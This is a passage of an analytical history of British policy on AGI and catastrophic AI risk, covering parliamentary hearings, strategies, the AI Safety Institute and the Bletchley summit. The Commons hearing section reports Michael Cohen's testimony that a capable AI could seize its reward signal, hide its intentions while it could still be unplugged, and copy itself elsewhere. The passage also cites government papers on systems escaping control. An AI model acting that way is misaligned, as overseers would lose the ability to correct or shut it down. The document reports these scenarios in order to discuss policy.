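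Ministers had also discussed AGI on page 17. They admitted that it might seem like science fiction, but wrote that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They recalled the AI winters and the promises that had always remained about 20 years away. They said their first focus was still on existing systems. They expected AI to change the world long before any system "wakes up", a phrase that suggests they associated the danger with machine consciousness. Bostrom's argument requires only a capable machine with the wrong goal, whether or not it is conscious.

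The chapter on governance ends with ten actions. The last two concern these risks, and ministers attached no budget to either. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks accurately, and the government would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". A summary near the front allows six months to set up teams that would watch for developments in AI safety, and puts the work on catastrophic risks in the longest timescale, 12 months and beyond.

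CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* welcomed the sentence on AGI in the National AI Strategy as the first of its kind from the government. In 2018, ministers had taken no position on superintelligence. But the sentence committed the government only to finding out more. Officials moved faster on a commitment in the same strategy that mattered for bias, which was to develop a standard for openness about the algorithms that public bodies use. The Central Digital and Data Office published one two months later.

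### Peers examine extreme risks

In October 2020, seven months into the pandemic, the House of Lords appointed a select committee on risk assessment and risk planning, which asked whether the government was ready for disasters it had not seen before. Its members included Martin Rees, who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER); Des Browne, a former defence secretary who was a visiting researcher at CSER; and Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords' inquiry into AI.

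The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) held a hearing on technology on 13 January 2021. Simon Beard of CSER warned that he would "sound a bit like a doom-monger", then talked about food supply, electricity and faults in computer networks. Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre compared AI to the steam engine. He said a committee studying steam 200 years earlier might have made rules to stop boilers exploding but missed the industrialisation of warfare and the growth of a new working class. He advised the government to start from outcomes it wanted to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI could make each more likely.

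John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* had been trying out GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, and worried that such systems would increase disinformation. He mentioned existential risk from AI only to illustrate how much experts disagree, citing Stuart Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks as opposite extremes. Rees asked about AI and cyber-attacks. The committee spent almost none of the session on machines beyond human control, although both its members and its witnesses included existential-risk researchers.

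The committee's report was more useful than the hearing to people who worried about such machines. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published on 3 December 2021 after 29 hearings with 85 witnesses, criticised the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document on which the public risk register is based. Officials assessed each risk over only the next two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the unit responsible, defended the two-year limit by arguing that longer forecasts are more uncertain. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer".

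Both men had a point. Suppose that a disaster cannot happen in the next five years but has a 2 per cent chance of happening in each of the ten years after that. An official looking two or five years ahead would put the risk at zero, but over 15 years it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. This calculation depends on knowing the annual probability, which nobody knows for AGI. The committee acknowledged the difficulty and noted that estimates of likelihood can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Before Covid-19, the 2017 risk register had expected a new infectious disease to cause up to 100 deaths in Britain.

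The peers recommended a five-year assessment, updated annually, with an additional 15-year assessment for slow-moving, unlikely and especially serious risks. They also wanted officials to judge each risk by how vulnerable the country was to it as well as how likely it was. That would help with AI, because a government can check whether it has a plan for a power grid failure without knowing whether an AI system or a solar storm would cause it.

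The committee had taken evidence on AI, but none of the report's boxed case studies is about it. They cover climate change, space weather, biological security, COVID-19, an Icelandic volcano and a damaged reservoir. CSER pointed out that earlier reports by its own researchers and their colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had included both the longer time frame and the proposal for a government chief risk officer. As in 2016, these researchers had more success with general proposals for how government should think about disasters than with warnings about AI.

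When the Lords debated the report on 12 January 2023, Clement-Jones spoke about AGI in stronger terms than he had in 2018. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), he named it alongside climate change as a risk to future generations for which assessment and planning were inadequate. That August, the government's new risk register listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem rather than a single emergency.

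### Regulators and "hypothetical" risks

Ministers had promised a white paper on regulating AI for early 2022. On 18 July that year they instead published a shorter policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2022). In it, the department said it would ask regulators to focus on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" and to consider guidance and voluntary measures first. It also said the government should regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself", as Nick Jennings had advised MPs in 2016.

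Ten months earlier, the same department, under the same secretary of state, Nadine Dorries, had written that it took non-aligned AGI seriously. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the strategy committed central government to studying AGI, while the policy paper was about regulators such as the Information Commissioner, who would have had nothing to inspect. The department also did not specify in its executive summary which risks it regarded as hypothetical. But AGI was hypothetical in the ordinary sense, so the regulators, who had legal powers over companies, had no reason to look at it.

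The department gave algorithmic bias more attention in the paper. It named bias among the risks that AI creates, and noted that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had made AI a priority and had promised guidance on how equality law applies to automated decisions.

### The Commons hearing of January 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 25 January 2023, MPs on the Commons science committee began an inquiry into how to govern AI. Greg Clark, the chair, had asked ChatGPT to suggest three questions for it, and found them uncannily similar to the committee's own. His clerks thought ChatGPT had probably drawn on the inquiry's terms of reference.

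The first witnesses, both from Oxford, were Michael Osborne, the professor who had called general AI "a very distant prospect" in 2016, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student. When the Conservative MP Tracey Crouch asked about risks, Cohen replied that superhuman AI carried a particular risk, "which is that it could kill everyone" (transcript, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

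Cohen explained the danger by comparing AI with animals. A trainer can teach a dog by giving it treats when it obeys. If the dog finds the cupboard where the trainer keeps the treats, it no longer has to obey. A bear in the woods would probably take the whole bag of treats from anyone who tried the same method. Developers train many AI systems with a signal that works like a treat. Cohen argued that a sufficiently capable system would do best by seizing control of the signal and stopping anyone from taking it back, which would leave people without the energy they need to live.

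This is Bostrom's argument about resources, with the reward itself as the final goal. It holds only if the system plans far ahead and treats reward as something to obtain. Cohen accepted the first condition. He said that systems which only predict, or only imitate people, should not behave this way, and he wanted regulation aimed at agents that make long-term plans using a learned model of the world. He thought regulators could look at how developers had designed the training procedure without having to understand the network it produced.

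Stephen Metcalfe, who had chaired the committee in late 2016, asked whether people could "just pull the plug". Cohen said they could today, but that a much cleverer system would avoid raising suspicion while it could still be unplugged, and would copy itself to another machine. Metcalfe thought this unrealistic and changed the subject. Aaron Bell, another Conservative, compared the fear to the idea that the particle accelerator at CERN might destroy the universe. Cohen answered that close study by academics had dispelled the worry about CERN but not the worry about AI.

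Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said. He called the bleak scenario realistic, and said that AI might pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. But he described current systems as very far from human-level intelligence. He said ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with only scissors and a sticking plaster, which almost any child could do. His concern was competition. Google had said publicly that it would reconsider how much risk it was willing to take because of pressure from OpenAI.

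The same two witnesses talked at length about bias. Osborne cited a recruitment program that Amazon had admitted favoured men. He first said that the police should not be allowed to use facial recognition, then said only that a ban deserved consideration. He also told a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and soon began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. He used the story to explain why fixing biased data is not enough. It illustrates the same problem as the vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt, and could equally have introduced Cohen's argument about extinction.

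MPs were hearing about extinction from a professor of machine learning before the open letters of that spring, and he did not think this risk conflicted with his concern about bias. The testimony was not a finding by the committee, let alone government policy.

### A white paper and a call for a pause

The new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology finally published the white paper on 29 March 2023. The government kept its focus on "the context in which AI is deployed" and set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply, but placed no new legal duty on them.

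That approach was hard to apply to *foundation models*, large models such as GPT-4 that developers train on broad data and other companies adapt for many purposes. A medicines regulator can examine a medical chatbot, and a financial regulator can examine one that gives advice on loans, but neither is responsible for the model on which both are built. The government recognised this problem. According to the law firm Walker Morris's (2023) summary of the paper, ministers promised to make large language models a core focus of monitoring, but thought specific regulatory action would be premature and might stifle innovation. They also listed existential risk from AGI among the unlikely but very serious dangers that a central team should watch for.

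In the same week, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The institute's 2015 letter had asked for research but had not called for any change in the pace of development. The British government, which had written its white paper before the letter became news, did not adopt the pause.

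The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, had wanted the government to pay more attention to extreme risks, but its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different rules from other AI. It also noted how much had happened since March, including "heightened concern around societal-scale risks".

### Sunak and the three companies

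On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. In a joint statement afterwards, they said they had discussed voluntary safety measures, international cooperation, and risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". They made no specific commitments, but the prime minister had now publicly endorsed the idea that AI might threaten human existence.

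Six days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three of Sunak's guests signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Sunak responded that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. The statement drew far more public attention than the Downing Street meeting on 24 May, but it came too late to be the reason existential threats were on that meeting's agenda.

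Sunak announced on 7 June, during a visit to Washington, that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. The following week he said that the three companies had agreed to give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise was voluntary, and the companies could decide what access meant.

### How the taskforce changed its purpose

The government had funded its taskforce on foundation models before catastrophe became a concern. When ministers created the taskforce in March, they intended it to help Britain keep up with other countries. As science secretary, Donelan (2023) told MPs in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that it would bring government and industry together to choose the right investments, "to ensure the UK builds its capability". Over the next eight months, ministers renamed it more than once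 and changed its purpose.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Main purpose the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| March | Foundation model taskforce announced | Build British capability in foundation models |
| 24 April | £100 million of initial funding | "Sovereign" capability and wide adoption of safe, reliable models |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth appointed as chair | Research on AI safety, ahead of the summit |
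| September | New name, Frontier AI Taskforce | Assess the risks of the most capable models |
| November | AI Safety Institute | Test advanced models, research safety and share findings |

The April description already included safety, so the change was one of emphasis, but it was large. A team building capability succeeds when British companies and hospitals use more AI, whereas one that tests for danger may succeed by finding a reason for a company to delay a product.

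Hogarth, an investor, had shifted his interests in the same direction. His 2018 essay "AI Nationalism" focused on national advantage, but in April 2023 he argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow down the race to "God-like AI". Ministers therefore knew his views when they appointed him chair two months later. He recruited researchers from AI companies and universities, and his advisory board included Bengio and the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

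The new job was mostly *evaluation*, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. To find out whether a model would help a terrorist, testers might ask 200 people with no laboratory training to plan a difficult experiment, using a harmless substitute for a dangerous virus. Half have only a search engine, and the other half also have the model. If five people in the first group and 30 in the second produce a workable plan, the model has made a serious difference. If the numbers are about the same, it adds little to what is already online. Such a test can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but a reassuring result holds only for the tasks and the model tested.

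### The frontier papers and Bletchley

Britain announced its plans at the UN, as Johnson had. According to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, Oliver Dowden told the General Assembly in September 2023 that the November summit would aim to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI, the government's new term for the most capable general-purpose models. The summit took place, unlike the one Johnson had announced.

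A week beforehand, on 26 October, the government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. Officials divided the risks into harms to society, misuse and loss of control. The first group included bias and unfairness, damage to public information and disruption of jobs. Misuse covered cyber-attacks, disinformation and help with biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control could happen because people gradually handed over decisions to systems they did not understand, or because a system worked to escape human control. The officials reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was.

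The Government Office for Science went a little further in a companion paper, concluding that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems. It added that many experts considered such a threat very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen. "Not enough evidence to rule out" is a low standard that many strange possibilities would meet, but for a danger of this size it was enough to justify paying people to look for evidence, as the government had started to do.

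In a speech the same day, Sunak said that people could lose control of AI completely in the most extreme and unlikely cases, but that nobody needed to worry about this yet. He announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, arguing that companies should not be left to assess the safety of their own AI. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

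The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked on German ciphers. On the first day the government published the Bletchley Declaration. Its 29 signatories were the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Britain. Accounts that give the number as 28 count only the countries.

The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned possible problems of control if systems did not follow human intentions. They did not use the words "extinction" or "AGI". They also said that governments needed to address fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias, though critics thought the summit gave these subjects too little time. The declaration was a political statement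 with no inspections or penalties, and the signatories accepted that each country might take a different approach.

On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help to test new models before and after release. The British government launched its institute at the same time. The following February, its response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, called the institute "the first government-backed organisation of its kind anywhere in the world".

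### No binding rules for developers

The institute could ask a company for a model, test it and report its findings, but it was not a regulator and could not demand access or prevent a release. Even if testers had found that a model made it much easier to produce a biological weapon, the company could lawfully have released it, although it would have had to defend the decision to ministers, customers and the press.

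In an interim report on 31 August 2023, the Commons science committee listed twelve challenges for governing AI, with bias first and existential risk last. It urged ministers to introduce an AI bill in the next parliamentary session and warned that other countries' rules might otherwise become the standard. The King's Speech on 7 November, five days after the summit, set out the government's planned laws and did not include a general AI bill. In the February 2024 response, ministers accepted that developers of the most capable systems might eventually need binding requirements, but did not introduce any.

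A later Labour government used similar language two years later. In a written answer on 17 December 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and described the institute's role as building evidence. In January 2026 a peer asked for a timetable for the government's promised law on AGI and superintelligence. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: UK Preparedness* (2026), the reply was that ministers were taking a "proportionate, context-based approach" and giving existing regulators principles to apply.

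## What drove the change in government policy?

Ministers changed policy in two steps. In September 2021 they wrote that they took the danger of AGI seriously, and between May and November 2023 they committed money, staff and an international summit to the issue. Commentators have attributed the change to advances in AI, to the experts who warned about them, to the donors behind those experts, to Britain's search for a role after Brexit, and to the AI companies. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the reasons ministers acted in 2023 may differ from the reasons they chose those particular measures.

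The evidence is mainly participants' recollections, press investigations and the order of events. It can make an explanation more or less plausible, but nobody can test what would have happened in 2023 without ChatGPT.

### Advances in AI

Ritchie and colleagues treat ChatGPT's release as the turning point in British policy. They report that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. Anyone could try it, so a minister who saw no importance in a program that plays Go could ask ChatGPT to draft a speech or explain a tax rule. Its ability to handle such different tasks also made AGI seem less far-fetched.

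Ian Hogarth, by then chair of the government's taskforce, told peers in September 2023 that the computing power available to a model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that investment in companies trying to build superintelligence had risen from $20 million to $20 billion (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Ritchie and colleagues cite a slower growth rate for computing power, fourfold a year, which would give a factor of about a million over ten years. Either way, the growth had been going on since AlexNet, so it cannot by itself explain why ministers acted when they did.

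The table gives the time from several events to 24 May 2023, when Rishi Sunak and the heads of three AI companies issued their joint statement mentioning "existential threats".

| Event | Date | Time until the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys DeepMind | January 2014 | 9 years 4 months |
| Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | 8 years 10 months |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 7 years 2 months |
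| Britain votes to leave the EU | June 2016 | 6 years 11 months |
| First Covid-19 lockdown | March 2020 | 3 years 2 months |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | Just under 6 months |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 2023 | 10 weeks |

Government policy changed within months of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is good evidence that those systems mattered. If DeepMind's results had been enough, the change should have come soon after 2014–2016.

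New models cannot explain everything, however. Ministers published their sentence on AGI 14 months before ChatGPT came out, when few people outside the field had used a language model. They were also slow to react to ChatGPT, writing in the white paper four months after its release that regulating such models would be premature. GPT-4 was then only two weeks old, so they may not have had time to reconsider. But in the eight weeks between the white paper and the Downing Street statement, no company released a more capable model, while ministers heard a series of public warnings.

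### Warnings from the people who built it

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had created AlexNet, resigned from Google that spring to speak freely about the risks. Hogarth and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of CSER had signed the March letter calling for a pause. The one-sentence statement on extinction followed at the end of May. Sunak announced his summit a few days later, when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

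Sunak gave the warnings as a reason. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," he told a technology conference in London in June, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). This may not have been his real reason, since the warnings were a convenient way to introduce a policy he had already chosen.

Two people with knowledge of the May meeting also told TIME that Sunak wanted to know why his guests had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But that statement came out six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen the text in advance, or the sources may have confused two events. Their account supports the view that expert opinion reached the prime minister, but it doesn't establish an exact sequence of cause and effect.

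Earlier warnings had little effect on policy. Hawking and Bostrom gave theirs in 2014, and Michael Cohen told MPs in January 2023, two months before the white paper, that AI could kill everyone. Warnings since then have also had limited success. In a 2026 article for The Spectator Australia, a campaigner from ControlAI wrote that more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed the group's statement on the extinction risk from AI, but admitted that Downing Street had "not yet caught up".

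The warnings of 2023 had two advantages over earlier ones. Ministers could try the technology themselves, and many of the people issuing the warnings had invented it or were selling it. A prime minister who cannot easily check Bostrom's premises can still see that inventors rarely turn against their own inventions. ChatGPT probably made the experts easier to believe, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the advances.

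Before ChatGPT, people were already trying, on a small scale, to persuade policymakers of the dangers of AGI. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and campaign groups. One had read theoretical work on AGI and then warned decision-makers about its dangers. Another said that people could rarely make a difference once political positions had "crystallised", which would make the years before ChatGPT a good time to try.

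One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that talk of global catastrophe scared senior leaders, and suggested the blander phrase "tail end risk mitigation". Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and then through the interviewees' own contacts, a method that can over-represent people who know and agree with each other. They do not claim their findings apply to policymakers in general. Their study makes it plausible that a few officials brought the idea of catastrophic risk into government, but it can't show that this happened with the 2021 strategy.

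### Cummings and his recruits

Dominic Cummings may have been one of the people who brought concern about AGI safety into government. He had written about it on his blog before he became Boris Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019, and in January 2020 he used the blog to invite "weirdos and misfits" to apply for jobs in Downing Street.

The neuroscientist James Phillips was one of his recruits. Phillips (2023) recalled in *Mind games* that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies and grew increasingly worried. The researchers believed they were much closer to superintelligence than public discussion suggested, and some were frightened because they did not know how to control what they were building. Phillips wrote that this was why the government was about to hold a summit.

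Phillips's article is first-hand evidence that such fears had reached the prime minister's staff, but weaker evidence that they led to the summit. Cummings left in November 2020, ten months before the National AI Strategy, and two more prime ministers took office before the summit. In July 2022, while Johnson was still prime minister, his government told regulators to ignore "hypothetical" risks, so if Cummings's team had convinced anyone, the belief had not spread far. Phillips was also arguing for regulation when he wrote the article, which gave him a reason to present the summit as a response to the fears he shared.

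Cummings's later remarks don't settle the matter. He predicted in an interview with City Journal that AI would make the future "unbelievably chaotic", but the interview took place years after he left government, when many other people were saying similar things.

Cummings may have had more influence through the people and organisations he left behind. Phillips helped create the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, according to Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*. ARIA had been Cummings's idea, and its chair was Matt Clifford, an investor whom Sunak later chose as one of his two representatives for the Bletchley summit. *Should we fear AI* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023) records that Phillips was also a lead author of a report on AI by the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. The Tony Blair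 Institute published it on 13 June 2023, five days before the government announced Hogarth's appointment. These connections show that people worried about AI had access to power, but not that Sunak would have acted differently without them.

### Effective altruism and its donors

*Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Many of its members concluded that reducing existential risk was among the best ways to do this, and rich supporters paid for research on AI. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, funded by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

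Critics say this money bought the change in policy. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) claims that about $500 million from effective altruists helped politicians become obsessed with AI, and that donations made small subcultures respectable through bodies such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The $500 million figure does not measure lobbying in Britain. The institute is also a poor example of the movement creating a concern from nothing, because it opened in 2005 with James Martin's money, before effective altruism had a name.

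The most detailed British investigation was by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published its findings two days before the summit. They included the following:

- David Krueger, one of the taskforce's expert researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. He had also helped Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, Mila, to get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy.
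- Paul Christiano, who was also on the taskforce, had been advising Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive director, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then his employer.
- Christiano's research centre was a partner in the summit, and the same executive director advised it.
- Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million from investors who included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind.

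The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not reply when The Citizens asked for comment. The taskforce had said in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest, and the government said Hogarth was responsible for dealing with his own conflicts. Neither statement included any member's declarations. One defender of effective altruism answered the wider charge that it has become a kind of religion by joking to Roytburg (2025) that he would like to see a cult that saved 50,000 lives a year.

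These questions about conflicts of interest are legitimate, but they are weak evidence about why policy changed. Sunak endorsed the concern about existential threats in May 2023, before the taskforce had a chair or these advisers. The advisers' grants might have influenced what they told him later, but not his earlier endorsement.

The grants also don't show that money created the beliefs. A donor who fears superintelligence will naturally fund researchers who fear it too. Jaan Tallinn and Shane Legg held their views by 2011, and Bostrom had been writing about the subject for longer. For most of the next decade the British government funded very little research on controlling advanced AI, so in 2023 almost any group of specialists would have included people with private funding. Google, which had little interest in paying people to slow it down, had also given or promised Mila $10 million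 since 2016, about four times as much as the Open Philanthropy grant.

The donors' money probably mattered most because it sustained research on catastrophic risk from AI during the 2010s, when universities and governments mostly ignored the danger. Without that money, fewer people would have studied the subject, and Sunak would have had fewer of them to hire.

### A role for Britain after Brexit

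Brexit gave ministers a reason to want a distinctive policy on AI. Oliver Dowden, then the minister for digital affairs, wrote in 2021 that leaving the EU was "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Sunak said in June 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Britain could no longer help write the EU's AI Act, but it could invite the EU, the United States and China to a meeting.

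Britain could not outspend American AI companies, so testing their models was one of the few ways it could afford to lead. Davies reports in *A Lost Decade* that Britain had only 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005. Its £100 million for the AI Safety Institute was about ten times the budget of the American equivalent, according to TIME.

Judgements of the summit at the time fit this explanation. Before it, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill) credited the prime minister for attempting global leadership despite criticism that the agenda was doom-laden. Afterwards, *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) called the result a major diplomatic breakthrough. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill) noted that Sunak had attracted the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, and the president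 of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen.

But the wish to lead does not explain why the government chose safety as its subject. In 2018 the Lords committee had also wanted Britain to lead, by hosting a London summit on the ethics of AI. Five years later the ambition was much the same, but the subject had become the safety of frontier AI. Brexit had also inspired boldness about AI. In her foreword to the 2023 white paper, Michelle Donelan celebrated Britain's freedom from EU rules and its chance to become an "AI superpower".

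Sunak's decision to invite China to the summit suggests that he wanted more than prestige. Some Conservatives objected, but his team thought an agreement would mean much less without China. That view was sensible if the aim was to reduce a global danger, though China's presence also made the summit look more important.

### Covid-19 as an example and a model

The pandemic gave British officials direct experience of a disaster that their risk register had badly underestimated. Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees thought governments would prepare for extreme risks only after something terrible had happened. One, speaking in late 2019, compared pandemics with terrorism before 11 September 2001 and feared the world would take pandemics seriously too late.

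Early in the pandemic, another interviewee, an official who worked on British research policy, answered a question about future technology. The official agreed that the answer would have been different a year earlier, because Covid-19 had "stress tested the UK". But the lessons the official drew were about responding to an emergency with small, quick teams that had direct links to central government and little red tape. They did not include the idea that AI might cause an emergency.

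In 2023, ministers modelled the foundation model taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. Phillips had worked on rapid Covid testing before he warned about AI. The pandemic therefore gave ministers a way to organise people, and may have made them more willing to believe in disasters they had not seen. It wasn't enough to change AI policy by itself, since Covid-19 had lasted more than two years when ministers gave regulators their July 2022 instructions.

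### What the companies stood to gain

The companies had at least two possible reasons to encourage fears of catastrophe. Talk of future machines might distract politicians from the harm that existing products were doing. It might also lead to rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage.

Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a smaller London company, told peers that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop. If the government required $5 million of safety tests for every large model, the tests would add 5 per cent to that cost but double the cost of a rival's $5 million model. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, told the same hearing that there was "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", because the big companies did not want competition from models that anyone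 could download and adapt. Brooks added that the race to build ever larger models was distracting people from what small firms and independent developers were doing.

The companies certainly had access to the government. Ritchie and colleagues say the three chief executives discussed existential risk with Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Calli Schroeder, a privacy lawyer quoted in EPIC's *The Guardian* (2023), criticised the disproportionate attention to technology leaders before the summit.

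TIME's sources remembered the meeting differently, saying that it began politely with economic opportunities and that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. Both accounts could be right about different parts of the meeting, but if TIME's sources are right, the companies did not have to put the risks on his agenda. The New Statesman (2026) describes Hassabis giving ministers a very different message, that language models would bring economic growth and take over administrative work from civil servants. A company that wants government contracts has good reason to promote these benefits and much less reason to warn customers that its product could be deadly.

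Britain imposed no binding rules on developers, which also fits badly with a plan to keep out competitors through regulation. But the lack of rules suited companies that preferred to avoid legal duties. Officials first asked for the weights of the most advanced models, a company's most valuable secret, but the companies refused. TIME reports that officials dropped the request, privately admitted that it had been a mistake, and decided it was more important to keep the companies cooperative. Davies feared that the AI Safety Institute would end up providing voluntary services to the companies.

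This pressure continued after the change of government. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but no such law followed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he was dealing with companies that spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and called for "a sense of humility". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing foreign investment may have been one reason for the delay. The interests of AI companies therefore explain the lack of legislation much better than they explain the alarm about catastrophic risk.

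### Who was ready when ministers became alarmed

The timing test may understate the research centres' influence. They could not make ministers worry in 2016, but they spent the following years training people and drafting proposals. On this view, that work determined what the government did once ChatGPT had made ministers worry. Political scientists use the term *policy window* for a short period when politicians want to act and will take up ideas that are already available.

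Jess Whittlestone, for example, started work on AI policy in 2018, held posts at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and CSER, and went on to lead AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. According to TIME's profile, she wanted to be known for taking extreme risks seriously without having ties to AI companies, and she doubted their promises of great social benefits. In August 2023 she and four colleagues produced *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, jointly with a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. It appeared after Sunak had announced the summit, so it did not cause his decision, but it gave officials preparing for the summit a detailed text to work from.

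The word "frontier" spread just as quickly. In 2023 Markus Anderljung, who later co-wrote Ritchie and colleagues' history, and others proposed special rules for models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Within the year, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft had formed a Frontier Model Forum, and the government had renamed its taskforce. Anderljung knows the debate from the inside because he took part in it, but he also has some stake in how important the idea looks in retrospect.

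The government was easy to influence at this point because it had little expertise. Davies writes that weak central institutions left technology policy reliant on "ministerial whim" and on outside expertise from industry. When a government in that position suddenly wants to test AI for dangerous capabilities, it has to hire people who have already thought about how to do it. Ministers put Hogarth in charge of this work, although they had not adopted the pause he had called for.

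This explanation accounts better for changes in people, vocabulary and priorities than for changes in law. Ministers adopted neither the independent regulator nor the incident-reporting system proposed in a policy professional's 2019 draft. The research community does seem to have redirected a taskforce that ministers had created for other reasons, but this is a smaller influence than the community's critics fear or its supporters might claim.

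### How the EU and the United States responded

The EU and the United States saw the same advances and also took up the dangers of the most capable models in 2023. The timing suggests a shared cause, and the obvious candidates are the new models and the international warnings that followed them. If Brexit or Cummings's recruits had been the main cause of British concern, the EU and the United States would have had no reason to act at about the same time.

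Their responses differed a great deal. The EU already had a bill, the AI Act, going through its institutions. As AlgorithmWatch explains, the Act sorts systems by use, banning a few, such as social scoring, and setting standards for others in areas such as transport and welfare. Like Britain's approach, this dealt poorly with models that have many uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose AI, and negotiators later agreed stricter ones for models that posed a "systemic risk". They initially defined these as models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, about 12 days. The Act became law in 2024.

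Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 over privacy concerns, which shows that worry about chatbots did not have to lead to worry about catastrophe.

American policy had focused on security and competition with China. A national commission warned in 2021 that the country was unprepared to compete in AI, and in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the US government restricted China's access to advanced chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, and required developers of systems more advanced than any that then existed to report their training runs and safety tests. This reporting requirement was formally stronger than what Britain asked of the same companies.

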